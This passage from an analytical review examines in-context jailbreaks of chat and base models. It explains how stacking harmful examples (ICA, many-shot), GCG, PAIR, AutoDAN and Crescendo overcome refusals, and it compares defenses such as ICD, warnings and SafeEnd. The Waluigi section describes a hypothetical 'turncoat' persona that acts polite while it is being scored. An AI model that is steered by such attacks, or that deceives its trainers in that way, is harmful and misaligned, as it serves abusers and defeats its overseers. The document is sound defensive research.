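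Wolf and colleagues' theorem is more realistic here because it lets both sources depend on earlier text, provided that the average evidence per sentence stays above β. They also give a version in which that evidence shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Under Wei and colleagues' constant Δ, the safe source's share falls exponentially, by a factor of about *e* with each harmful example once the harmful source dominates. Anil and colleagues later measured a slower, power-law change with hundreds of examples.

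The assumption about requests is doubtful too, because a prompt full of requests for insults is more likely to come from a page of insults than from a polite help line. If so, one safe example would offset less than one harmful example, because its refusal points to the safe source but its request points to the harmful one, while both parts of a harmful example point to the harmful source. The prompt's layout may also be evidence of what kind of document it is. Such evidence can help the developer as well, which may partly explain why URIAL still worked with a single polite answer and no refusal.

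The sum in the log-odds is the same whatever order the examples come in, but order does affect real models. When Xie and colleagues gave a small model the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, its accuracy varied by 10 to 40%, and they cite similar results for GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest defending against harmful examples by placing safe ones after the existing conversation, although the placement would make no difference in their own theoretical model.

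Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. A Bayesian forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If a model gives a 30% chance that the next reply is an insult, its forecast for the reply after that should also be 30%, averaged over the possible next replies. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it applies when the order of the examples carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in place of human experts in statistics, describes evidence from 2024 that language models violate this property, but also cites work from the same year suggesting that in-context learning is consistent with Bayesian learning. The mixture formulas are probably best used as a guide to the direction of each effect. Wei and colleagues give no measured values of λ or Δ, so the figure of nine examples is an illustration, not a prediction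 about any particular model.

Limiting the mixture to two sources also matters. A base model often neither refuses nor answers, and the mixture has no source for that behavior. There may also be sources that behave well for a while and then stop.

### The Waluigi effect

In the two-source model, safe text can only help. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argued that it can also backfire. The essay appeared in March on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, and is named after the roguish counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it, and applies this to prompts as well. In one of the essay's prompts, a character called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible. Nardo suggests that anyone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel would suspect Bob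 of secretly liking croissants.

The essay gives three reasons and treats them as versions of the same idea. Rules tend to appear near violations, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there do discuss them. Specifying a character takes a lot of information, but specifying its reverse takes very little more. And fiction often pairs a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits.

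In terms of mixtures, Nardo adds a third source, a turncoat who acts like the polite assistant until the moment of betrayal. Suppose the initial shares are 90% for the polite source, 9% for an openly rude one and 1% for the turncoat. Polite examples eliminate the openly rude source, but they are just as likely to come from the turncoat as from the polite source. The examples therefore cut the combined share of the two bad sources from 10% to about 1.1%, all of it the turncoat's, and adding more can't reduce it further. For the safety prompt to do net harm, its text would have to be much more typical of a turncoat than of a polite source, which is what Nardo's point about rules implies. The replies in which Gopher stated its rules and then broke them fit this idea but don't establish it.

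Nardo also conjectured that a model would eventually get stuck in the bad character. A single insult rules out a character that never insults anyone, but a bad character can pretend to be polite, so polite replies never rule it out. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and did not become friendly again.

Commenters found a mistake in this argument. Suppose the polite source is always polite, the turncoat insults half the time, and the two start out equally likely. Each polite reply doubles the odds in favor of the polite source, so after ten they are 1,024 to 1. The chance that an insult ever appears is 50%, not 100%. Nardo agreed that this was probably right. Other commenters defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text. If only the last ten replies count, the turncoat's share can't fall below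 1 in 1,025, so an insult will eventually come, after about 2,050 more replies on average. If the turncoat never goes back to being polite, the model then stays rude. Nardo agreed that limited context favors the turncoat but withdrew the claim that the change is inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

The change may not be permanent either. Fiction has plenty of gruff characters who turn out to be kind, so rude replies don't completely rule out that a good character is writing them. One commenter tried Nardo's method on ChatGPT and got one forbidden answer, then a refusal when the story continued. Nardo attributed the refusal to the way the commenter had continued the story. This exchange is about as weak as the Bing transcripts as evidence.

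Nardo was especially pessimistic about reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguing that a turncoat would behave well while people were scoring its replies and so survive the training. A commenter answered that surviving training doesn't make the turncoat more likely. If the turncoat and the polite source give identical replies during training, the training doesn't favor either one, so in the mixture arithmetic the ratio between them stays at 1 to 90. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a response from September 2023, makes a narrower objection: if a desirable property is simple and both it and its opposite are already in the training data, optimizing for the property won't make the opposite easier to bring out.

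LessWrong's short reference entry *Waluigi Effect* counts most chatbot jailbreaks (prompts that get a chat model past its refusals) as examples of the effect. But a jailbreak only shows that harmful behavior is possible. Nardo claims that safety measures make such behavior easier to produce, and testing that requires running the same attack with and without the safety measure. One commenter proposed comparing base models with their trained versions in this way and registering the predictions in advance. Wei and colleagues made the comparison for prompts on Vicuna. Harmful examples succeeded less often when safe examples came first, so the safe examples did not backfire, at least in that model.

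## What a few harmful examples do, 2023–2024

Wei and colleagues tested their theory with their In-Context Attack (ICA). The attacker places a few harmful examples before a harmful request and sends the whole text as one prompt. The examples don't have to be about the same subject as the request, so an attacker can reuse them for other requests and other models. A base model may refuse few harmful requests even without such examples, and the examples then have a different effect, which Wang and colleagues measured in 2024.

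### ICA on four chat models

Wei and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7b-chat, Qwen-7B and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They took requests from AdvBench, which has about 500 harmful requests, and the newer HarmBench, which also covers copyright violations and requests that come with background text. On AdvBench, they judged each reply by keyword matching and with HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained to recognize harmful replies. When the two disagreed, a person decided. On HarmBench, they used only the classifier. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the success rates.

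| Harmful examples | Vicuna, AdvBench | Llama 2, AdvBench | Qwen, AdvBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | Vicuna, HarmBench | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% | 59% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% | 62% | 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% | – | 65% |

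A dash means the examples did not fit. Vicuna and Qwen could read 4,096 tokens at once, enough for 15 examples, while Llama 2's long system message left room for only ten. Each model kept its official system message, so the attacker added to the developer's text rather than replacing it.

With five examples, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on AdvBench was 1%, but ten more examples raised it to 79%. A test that stopped at five would have been badly misleading. These models are all from 2023, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a tester could make the same mistake with any model that has room for more examples than they try.

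The attack's success rate against Vicuna also differed between the two collections, reaching 89% on AdvBench but leveling off at about 60% on HarmBench. This may be because Wei and colleagues took the requests in their examples from AdvBench, so the examples were more similar to the AdvBench test requests. The different judging procedures may also have contributed.

On HarmBench, ICA did about as well as attacks that require much more computation. Its average success rate on five open models was 59.8%, compared with 58.8% for GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters. On GPT-4, ICA succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 43% for the next best attack. Wei and colleagues took the figures for the other attacks from the benchmark's published results.

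### A second set of results

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower success rates for ICA, one of 11 attacks it tested in a common framework using AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the replies. ICA succeeded on 51% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 81% with Vicuna-13B, but on only 1% with GPT-4 and none with Llama-2-7b-chat or GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though the 11 attacks averaged 57% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

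The number of examples may explain much of the disagreement. With five examples, Wei and colleagues measured rates of 45% for Vicuna-7B and 1% for GPT-4, close to what Zhou and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues followed the settings in each attack's original paper, and they may have used an earlier version of the ICA paper, since the version with HarmBench results dates from 2024 at the earliest. Llama 2 fits this explanation less well, with 12% at five examples in one study and 0% in the other.

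The choice of judge could also affect the results. Zhou and colleagues compared several judges on 400 replies that people had labeled. Keyword matching wrongly counted 40% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes, while GPT-4 Turbo did so for 7%. Wei and colleagues' procedure should be much more accurate than keyword matching alone, because a keyword error would normally make the two judges disagree, and a person would then check the reply. The 1% success rate they reported for Vicuna without examples also shows that the procedure rarely mistook an ordinary refusal for a success.

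However, Nguyen and colleagues' result for Vicuna-7B is hard to reconcile with these figures. Using their trained classifier, they measured a success rate of only 4% with twenty harmful examples, while Wei and colleagues measured 62% with fifteen, using HarmBench's classifier. The two teams used different examples, requests and classifiers, and any of these could explain part of the gap. The safest conclusion is that ICA could overcome the refusals of several 2023 chat models, but its success rate depended heavily on how it was tested.

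### Whether every example adds the same amount

In the two-source model, each harmful example raises the log-odds of the harmful source by the same amount, Δ. If nearly all replies from the harmful source count as successes and nearly all from the safe source as failures, the log-odds of the success rate should rise linearly with the number of examples. Wei and colleagues did not check this, but their published rates for Vicuna on AdvBench allow a rough check. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a rate of 50% has log-odds of 0.

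| Harmful examples | Success rate | Log-odds | Gain per added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −4.6 | – |
| 1 | 8% | −2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 45% | −0.2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 87% | 1.9 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 89% | 2.1 | 0.04 |

The gain in log-odds per example is not constant. If every example had added as much as the first, five would have brought the success rate to 99.8% instead of 45%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since the first example added at least 1.7 to the log-odds even if the starting rate was really 1.5%.

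The leveling off after ten examples is weaker evidence against the two-source model. Some replies from the harmful source may be too vague or garbled to count as successes, which would cap the measured rate. With a cap of 90%, a success rate of 45% would mean the two sources were equally likely. The gains per example would then be 0.58 between one and five examples, 0.67 between five and ten, and 0.22 between ten and fifteen. Apart from the first example, the increase would be fairly close to a straight line until the rate nears the cap.

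Averaging over requests can also flatten the line. Suppose that every example adds exactly 1 to the log-odds for every request, but half the requests start at −2 and half at −8. The overall success rate would be about 25% after two examples, 50% after five and 75% after eight. Over that range, the log-odds of the overall rate would rise by only about 0.37 per example instead of 1. To test the two-source model properly, researchers would need to measure the log-odds of individual requests.

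GPT-4's rates are also inconclusive. Its log-odds on AdvBench rose by 0.89 per example between five and ten examples, by 0.30 between ten and fifteen, and by less than 0.03 after that. Its rates with no examples and with one example both rounded to 0%, so they can't show whether the first example had an unusually large effect. Qwen's log-odds rose by about 1.1 per example between one and five examples, then hardly at all, although its success rate was still only 43%. A ceiling could explain this too, but it would have to be much lower than Vicuna's.

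Later work supports the idea that each further example counts for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, avoided the problem of judging replies by asking chat models yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the examples gave the answers of a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a nihilist. The researchers could then read the probability of the persona's answer directly from the model. In their formula, the log-odds after *N* examples are a straight line in

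$$N^{1-\alpha}$$

where α determines how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks. With α = 0, every example counts equally, as in the two-source model. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the shift. Across five personas, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including runs in which the researchers also altered the model's internal activations.

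This formula keeps the Bayesian picture of two competing sources but no longer assumes that each example is equally strong evidence. It also explains why a success rate can seem to jump. The same shift in log-odds moves a probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 27% to 73%, so the rate changes fastest near 50%. GPT-4's rise from 1% to 46% between five and ten examples therefore doesn't need a special explanation, such as a threshold at which its safety training fails.

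### Harmful examples in base models

Wang and colleagues tested base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 240 harmful requests, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibits, including fraud, malware and hate speech. GPT-4 scored the replies on the five measures described earlier: relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. Relevance is the closest to an attack success rate. A reply scores 5 if it does what the malicious user asked and 1 if it refuses or is off topic.

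The comparison included URIAL, the safety prompt with three examples, and two other ways of getting a model to answer. One was a set of three plain question-and-answer pairs from Wang and colleagues' own dataset. The other was Shadow Alignment, which trains a chat model on a small amount of harmful data. These are the relevance scores for the Llama 2 models:

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
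| Base model, question template only | 3.93 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Base model, URIAL | 2.52 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Base model, plain examples | 4.57 | 4.75 | 4.72 |
| Base model, Wang and colleagues' harmful examples | 4.44 | 4.25 | 4.22 |
| Chat model after Shadow Alignment | 3.92 | 3.28 | 3.14 |

URIAL lowered relevance at every model size, and by more in the two larger models. Replies with URIAL scored at least 4.90 for clarity, so the low relevance scores probably reflect coherent refusals rather than rambling. With harmful examples, relevance was above 4 at every size. Two other base models showed a similar pattern. Relevance was 2.57 with URIAL and 4.41 with the harmful examples in Baichuan2-7b, and 3.02 and 4.30 in InternLM-7b.

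In chat models, as in ICA, harmful examples mainly have to overcome refusals, but in these base models their main effect was to make the harmful answers more useful. Llama-2-7b often complied even without examples, but its answers were poor. Adding the harmful examples raised its relevance score by only 0.51, compared with 1.92 for depth and 1.34 for detail. The plain examples produced slightly higher relevance than the harmful ones, but at 7B they scored only 2.78 for depth and 2.55 for detail.

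This makes base models a risk even when an attacker lacks the equipment to train a model. Base models given harmful examples outscored the retrained chat models at every Llama 2 size, both on relevance and the average of all five measures. The comparison somewhat favors the base models, though, because the retrained models received only the request in a question template, and examples might have improved their answers.

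### Why the average score is misleading

Wang and colleagues measured risk mainly by averaging the five scores. By that average, Llama-2-70b was riskier with URIAL (3.29) than with no safety prompt (3.13). But relevance was only 1.22 with URIAL, compared with 3.55 without it, so the model was obeying far fewer of the harmful requests with URIAL.

This happens because a good refusal can score well for clarity, factual accuracy and depth (how much support a reply gives for what it says). Llama-2-70b scored higher on all three under URIAL (4.99, 4.99 and 3.77) than with harmful examples (4.97, 4.85 and 3.65). The average therefore shrinks the difference between refusing and complying. For this model, the two prompts are 0.91 apart on the average but 3.00 apart on relevance.

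A better method would be to check first whether each reply complies, then score only the compliant replies for quality. Even a well-written refusal would then add nothing to the measured risk. The existing relevance scores can't replace this check, because an average of 3.5 could come from many partly compliant replies or from a mix of full compliance and outright refusal.

### How many harmful examples a base model needs

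Wang and colleagues found that the risk score leveled off at three harmful examples in Llama 2 7B and 13B, while ICA needed ten or more to reach its highest rates on Vicuna and GPT-4. The two-source model predicts a difference in this direction, since a model without safety training should start with a larger harmful share λ. But the two experiments measured different things. A base model that already complies with most requests has little room to become more compliant, so its score may level off once the examples have shown it how to lay out an answer.

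Wang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful examples while keeping the total fixed. The risk score rose with the harmful share in both models. Their main text doesn't specify what the other examples were, which limits what we can conclude about safety prompts. The experiment tested safe examples directly against harmful ones only if the others were refusals, rather than ordinary questions with helpful answers. Each added harmful example also replaced another example, so the result doesn't separate the effect of adding harmful examples from the effect of removing the others.

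The comparison with URIAL has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues replaced the safety prompt with harmful examples, so the two never appeared together. At 70 billion parameters, relevance was 1.22 with URIAL, 3.55 with only a question template, and 4.22 with harmful examples. Deleting the safety prompt therefore accounts for 2.33 of the 3.00-point difference between URIAL and harmful examples, or 78%. The proportion is 81% at 13B and 73% at 7B.

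The experiment gives no evidence about how a base model behind a developer's safety prompt would respond if a user added three harmful examples at the end. Relevance might stay close to URIAL's 1.22 or rise above 4.

### Later tests of base models and mixed examples

No published study appears to have put refusals and harmful examples together in a base model's prompt and varied the number of each. Wei and colleagues combined them when testing their In-Context Defense (ICD), but only on Vicuna, a chat model. Two later studies each cover part of the question.

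Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled prompts with examples from several datasets, including harmful examples based on HarmBench, and recorded how probable the model found each successive reply. They then fitted a formula with two competing sources, much like Wei and colleagues' model. In this formula, the log-odds after *n* examples are

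$$\ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}+Kn\,\ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

Here ρ⁺ is the initial share of the source behind the examples, and ρ⁻ is the initial share of its rival. *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the probabilities of an example under those two sources, and *K* measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. *K* can differ between models, but every example within a prompt counts equally.

The chat version had lower initial shares for unsafe behavior than the base version, but with enough harmful examples, the harmful source dominated in both. Arora and colleagues conclude that safety training made harmful behavior less likely at the start but no harder to bring out through examples. They are cautious about the underlying theory because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about as well. Their prompts also contained no refusals, so the base model again had nothing opposing the harmful examples.

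Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, combined harmful examples with benign ones, in which the assistant gives a helpful answer to an innocent request. None of the examples were refusals. This tests whether a model learns a general rule that the assistant does whatever people ask. If it does, benign examples should also make harmful answers more likely.

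They tested four chat models on 1,404 harmful requests and counted every reply that a classifier did not label a refusal as compliance. Compliance rose with the number of harmful examples in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, it stayed low even when all 128 examples were harmful. To separate the two kinds of example, Dai and Patel fitted

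$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0+\beta_1\log(N_h+1)+\beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

where *p* is the compliance rate, *N*ₕ is the number of harmful examples and *N*_b is the number of benign ones. The logarithms mean that each further example counts for less. Vicuna's rates on AdvBench fit this pattern better than they fit a constant gain, at least up to ten examples. Its log-odds rose by between 2.0 and 3.5 for every unit of ln(*n* + 1), while the gain per example fell to a fifth of its initial value.

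The sign of β₂ shows what the benign examples did:

- In Llama and Gemma it was negative, at −0.18 and −0.20, so benign examples made harmful answers less likely. If the logarithms are natural, 31 benign examples would lower a compliance rate of 50% to about 35% in Llama and 33% in Gemma.
- In OLMo it was −0.01, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.
- In GPT-OSS it was 0.03, a slight increase in harmful answers.

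Every model responded differently to the two kinds of example. The results for Llama and Gemma suggest that ordinary helpfulness can itself be evidence that the assistant is careful. This may be part of why URIAL worked on Llama-2-70b with a single example about renewable energy.

A base model might respond differently, however. Dai and Patel also tested OLMo at earlier stages of its training. In the version trained only on sample answers, β₂ was 0.09, so benign examples increased harmful compliance. The effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better replies. The earlier version is the closest to a base model in the study, and it seemed to learn something like a general rule of compliance. If that also holds for base models, a safety prompt made up mostly of helpful answers could make a user's harmful examples more effective. This is speculative, because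 even the earlier version had been trained as an assistant, and Dai and Patel leave base models for future work.

They also tested the effect of order, using 32 benign and 32 harmful examples. In the three susceptible models, compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last. Putting them first lowered it by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Unlike in the two-source model, the later examples had more influence, which gives the user's text an advantage over any safety prompt that comes before it.

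## Safe examples as a defense, from 2023

Since a few examples can teach a chat model to comply with harmful requests, Wei and colleagues tried using a few refusals that could teach it to refuse them. They called this In-Context Defense (ICD) and presented it in the same paper as ICA. The developer sends one or two harmful requests to a chat model with no attack attached, keeps the refusals, and puts these exchanges before the user's input. ICD doesn't require access to the model's weights or its system message, so a company building a product on somebody else's model can use it too.

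### ICD against four other attacks

Wei and colleagues took the requests for their safe examples from AdvBench and had Vicuna write the refusals. They then tried four attacks that don't rely on harmful examples:

- GCG-T ("T" for transfer) adds a string of characters that an automated search found by attacking other models.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request over 20 steps, using the target's replies as feedback.
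- GCG searches for the string on the target model itself.
- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a passage that goes before the request.

The GCG and AutoDAN searches ran with the safe examples already in the prompt, so these attacks could adapt to the defense. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, first with no defense and then with two safe examples.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
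|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| GCG, adaptive | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | – |
| AutoDAN, adaptive | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | – |

ICD worked best against GCG-T on Vicuna, where one example refusal cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 12% and a second cut it to 4%. Self-Reminder, a defense that adds a written safety instruction to the system message, only cut it to 39%. Two examples added only about 2% to Vicuna's running time and less than 1% to GPT-4's. With ICD, Vicuna's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, went from 70.3 to 69.8, and GPT-4's went from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, Vicuna went from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4 from 8.89 to 9.24.

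GCG-T is a lenient test of the defense, though, because its strings come from a search on other models with no safe examples in the prompt. Such strings can fail when the prompt around them changes. When Anil and colleagues combined GCG strings with harmful examples, the strings helped much less in longer prompts, and they suspected that a string works only near the position it was optimized for. Adding two refusals also changes the prompt around the string, so any two exchanges might have caused some of the drop on Vicuna. A control with two ordinary questions and answers of the same length would test this.

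The adaptive version of GCG runs its search with the defense in place. Its success rate on Vicuna was still 75%, only a little lower than without the defense. ICD did better on Llama 2 and Qwen, where it cut the success rates of both adaptive attacks by roughly half or more.

On Vicuna, the same two refusals had very different effects on different attacks. In the two-source model from earlier, every safe example lowers the log-odds of a harmful reply by the same Δ, whatever the attack. But the published rates imply drops of 3.6 for GCG-T, 1.8 for adaptive GCG, 0.9 for AutoDAN and 0.4 for PAIR. Averaging over requests distorts these figures a little, but hardly enough to explain an eightfold difference. The refusals may have had little effect on PAIR because its rewritten requests no longer look like the blunt requests in the safe examples. That can't be the whole explanation, since two refusals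 nearly stopped PAIR on Llama 2 and GPT-4. Those models may have had stronger refusal training for the examples to build on.

### Two refusals against ten harmful examples

Wei and colleagues also tested ICD against ICA, but only on Vicuna. The prompt began with the developer's example refusals, followed by the attacker's harmful examples and then the harmful request. The attacker's examples accumulate on top of the refusals, which the attacker can't delete.

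In the two-source model, two safe examples cancel two harmful ones, so five harmful examples after two refusals should work as well as three harmful examples alone. Wei and colleagues didn't test three, but linear interpolation between their undefended rates for one and five examples gives about 27%. Likewise, ten harmful examples after two refusals should work as well as eight alone, or about 70%. The last column of the table shows these rough estimates, which Wei and colleagues did not make.

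| Harmful examples | No defense | One refusal first | Two refusals first | Predicted for two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% | 1% or less |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% | about 27% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% | about 70% |

The prediction overestimates the defense at five harmful examples and underestimates it at ten. Interpolating in log-odds instead of percentages gives predictions of 21% and 74%, so the mismatch doesn't come from using a straight line. Two refusals canceled the effect of about one harmful example when there were five, but nearly four when there were ten.

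It is unclear why the refusals should work better against the longer attack. The rates are averages over three runs with different examples, and Wei and colleagues give no error bars, so part of the pattern may be noise. Any refusal may also change how the model interprets the conversation. One refusal placed before ten harmful examples shows an assistant that sometimes refuses, rather than one that always complies. That would fit the small effect of the second refusal, which lowered the success rate by only one to three percentage points.

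The attacker has an easier job than the developer. Without a defense, five harmful examples succeeded 45% of the time. After the developer added two refusals, the attacker could succeed 56% of the time by adding five more harmful examples.

### Twenty refusals against 205

Anil and colleagues tested ICD against attacks with a far larger number of harmful examples, from 8 to 205. They used Claude 2.0, a chat model that Anthropic released in 2023. They collected 20 refusals from the model, checked them by hand, and put the same 20 before every attack prompt.

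Against attacks with 205 harmful examples, ICD lowered the success rate from 61% to 54% on requests concerning deception. If each refusal cancelled one harmful example, 185 would remain, so a small effect is about what we would expect. The effect was also minor against shorter attacks. Anil and colleagues considered adding more refusals to match longer attacks but thought it impractical to keep adjusting a defense to the size of the attack.

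Plain warnings worked far better. Cautionary Warning Defense added a paragraph before the user's text, telling the model that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, that it should reflect before answering, and that it was free to refuse. A one-sentence reminder followed the user's text. With both in place, the attack's success rate at 205 examples was 2%.

Instructions seem to have worked better than examples here, whereas Huang and colleagues found that URIAL's examples did more for safety in base models than its written rules. Both results could hold, because Claude 2.0 had been trained to follow instructions and a base model has not. But the two defenses also differed in position. All 20 refusals came before the 205 harmful examples, while part of the warning came after them, right before the reply. Testing the warning's opening paragraph and closing reminder separately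 would show how much of the benefit came from placing text right before the reply. The attack prompts also contained nothing aimed at the warning, and ICD too looked much better before attackers adapted to it.

The figures are the same in the April 2024 preprint and in the version that appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues credit the drop from 61% to 2% to one of a family of methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt". They mention neither the warning text nor ICD there, so a reader could easily conclude that a program detected the attacks and blocked them. In the paper, however, the 2% result comes from adding the same warning to every prompt, with no detection step.

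### What a single refusal has to contain

In base models, the wording of one refusal can matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three questions, headings and system text but replaced its answers with GPT-4's. In the one example about safety, a user wants to hurt a friend. URIAL's answer is an outright refusal, while GPT-4's contains sympathy, arguments against revenge and plenty of sensible advice, but no explicit refusal.

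Huang and colleagues then took the sentence that URIAL uses to decline and inserted it into GPT-4's answer. They scored each version for safety as before, on the same Llama 2 base models.

| Example answers | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4's | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4's, plus one sentence of refusal | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

With GPT-4's answers, the smallest model gave fully safe replies to some requests and very unsafe ones to others, which the averages don't show. None of its 100 replies got the lowest score with URIAL's answers, but with GPT-4's, 32 got the lowest and 58 got the highest. Adding the sentence reduced the 32 to 23.

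So a reply that a person would consider responsible can still be a poor safe example. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a refusal depends on a few tokens near its start, because an answer with no explicit refusal gives a small model no such tokens to copy. The sentence restored only about a quarter of the lost safety at 7 billion parameters and about half at 13 billion. The rest of the loss may come from the other two answers, which Huang and colleagues also replaced, or from the general style. The 7-billion-parameter model's replies were about three times as long with GPT-4's answers as with URIAL's.

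The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored almost perfectly even without an explicit refusal. It could evidently infer from a disapproving answer that the assistant was careful. However, none of these prompts contained harmful examples, so we don't know whether an explicit refusal would help the model maintain that score under attack.

### Choosing examples to match the attack

ICD uses the same refusals for every request. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) instead describes a system that keeps a large library of safe examples and picks the most relevant ones for each request. In its experiments, even a small number of safe examples sharply reduced the success rate of simulated jailbreaks like those that circulate among users.

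Attacks that nobody has seen before are harder to defend against. The researchers wrote safe examples for three new attacks and added them to libraries of 500 to 50,000 examples. A few additions per attack were enough for the system to find the right ones reliably. A developer can therefore respond quickly by writing a few examples instead of retraining the model, but only after someone notices the attack. Even when the system finds the right example, the model still has to follow it when the user's text encourages the opposite behavior.

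Safe examples can also interfere with the rest of the safety prompt. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared role prompts, system messages that tell the model what it is (such as a safe AI assistant), with task prompts, which tell it what to do (such as generate safe responses). They tested several model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, against six jailbreaks, most of them fixed templates such as personas that ignore the rules. Adding safe examples raised the share of safe replies by 2.0% on average with role prompts and lowered it by 6.6% with task prompts. The largest drop was 21.2%. Models in a reasoning mode were more vulnerable both to the jailbreaks and to the harmful side effect of the examples.

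The explanation that Wang, Yang and colleagues give is less convincing than the measurements. For role prompts, they use the Bayesian account: safe replies are more likely from a safe assistant, so they strengthen the role. For task prompts, they argue that examples draw attention away from the instruction. If the instruction has length *L*₀ and the examples have length *L*_F, the attention left for the instruction falls roughly as

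$$\frac{L_0}{L_0+L_F}$$

But a role prompt is also a short text at the start of the prompt, so the same examples would dilute it just as much. Safe replies should also strengthen a safe source under a task prompt. Neither argument therefore explains why the two kinds of prompt gave opposite results. Another argument is that examples push the instruction toward the middle of the prompt, where models retrieve information less well. But in the paper's own layout, the instruction comes first and stays first when examples are added after it.

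Whether or not the theory is right, a developer has to test the whole prompt together, because a refusal example that helps with one system message may hurt with another. The average benefit with role prompts was also modest, much smaller than the drop from 60% to 4% that made ICD look promising on Vicuna.

### Putting the refusal last

Wei and colleagues' suggestion of placing safe examples after the conversation is worth trying. Dai and Patel found that later examples in a prompt had more influence in three of their four models, and the reminder in Anil and colleagues' warning defense also came last. Placing safe examples last would also remove the attacker's main advantage, since a user can add any number of harmful examples but can't write anything after text that the developer appends.

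In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a defense called SafeEnd on this idea. It appends one fixed exchange, a malicious request and an explicit refusal, directly after the user's text. They tested it on four chat models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks included long runs of harmful examples and Crescendo, which starts a conversation innocently and escalates over several turns. They report that SafeEnd substantially reduces the success rates of such attacks while preserving performance on general and long-document tasks.

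They based the design on an experiment with the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. They plotted these in two dimensions, where harmful and harmless requests fall in different regions. With one harmful example, the request sat among the harmful requests, and the model refused it. With 2, 4 and 8, it moved steadily closer to the harmless requests, and with 16 it sat entirely among them. On this evidence, the examples gradually make a harmful request look harmless to the part of the model that triggers refusals.

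Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of training, in which each harmful example shifts the activations roughly as a step of training on that example would. A refusal should then push them back:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

Here Δ*Z*(*x*) is the total shift for the request *x*, and the two terms are the shifts due to the harmful examples and the refusal. They argue that one refusal could outweigh many harmful examples because safety training maps many kinds of harmful request to a narrow range of refusals. A single refusal therefore causes a strong, concentrated shift, while harmful examples cause shifts in scattered directions.

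This account doesn't adequately explain the two most important facts, that the refusal works when it comes last and that more harmful examples have a stronger effect. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the formula gives no reason to put the refusal last. These models also process text from left to right, so a refusal after the request can change the activations only at later tokens, not at the request itself. The formula for the harmful shift averages over the examples, so sixteen similar examples would produce about the same shift as one, unless the size of the training step somehow grew with their number. And if one refusal really outweighed any number of harmful examples wherever it stood, ICD should have worked far better for Anil and colleagues, who used 20 refusals. Recency is a simpler explanation for SafeEnd's success.

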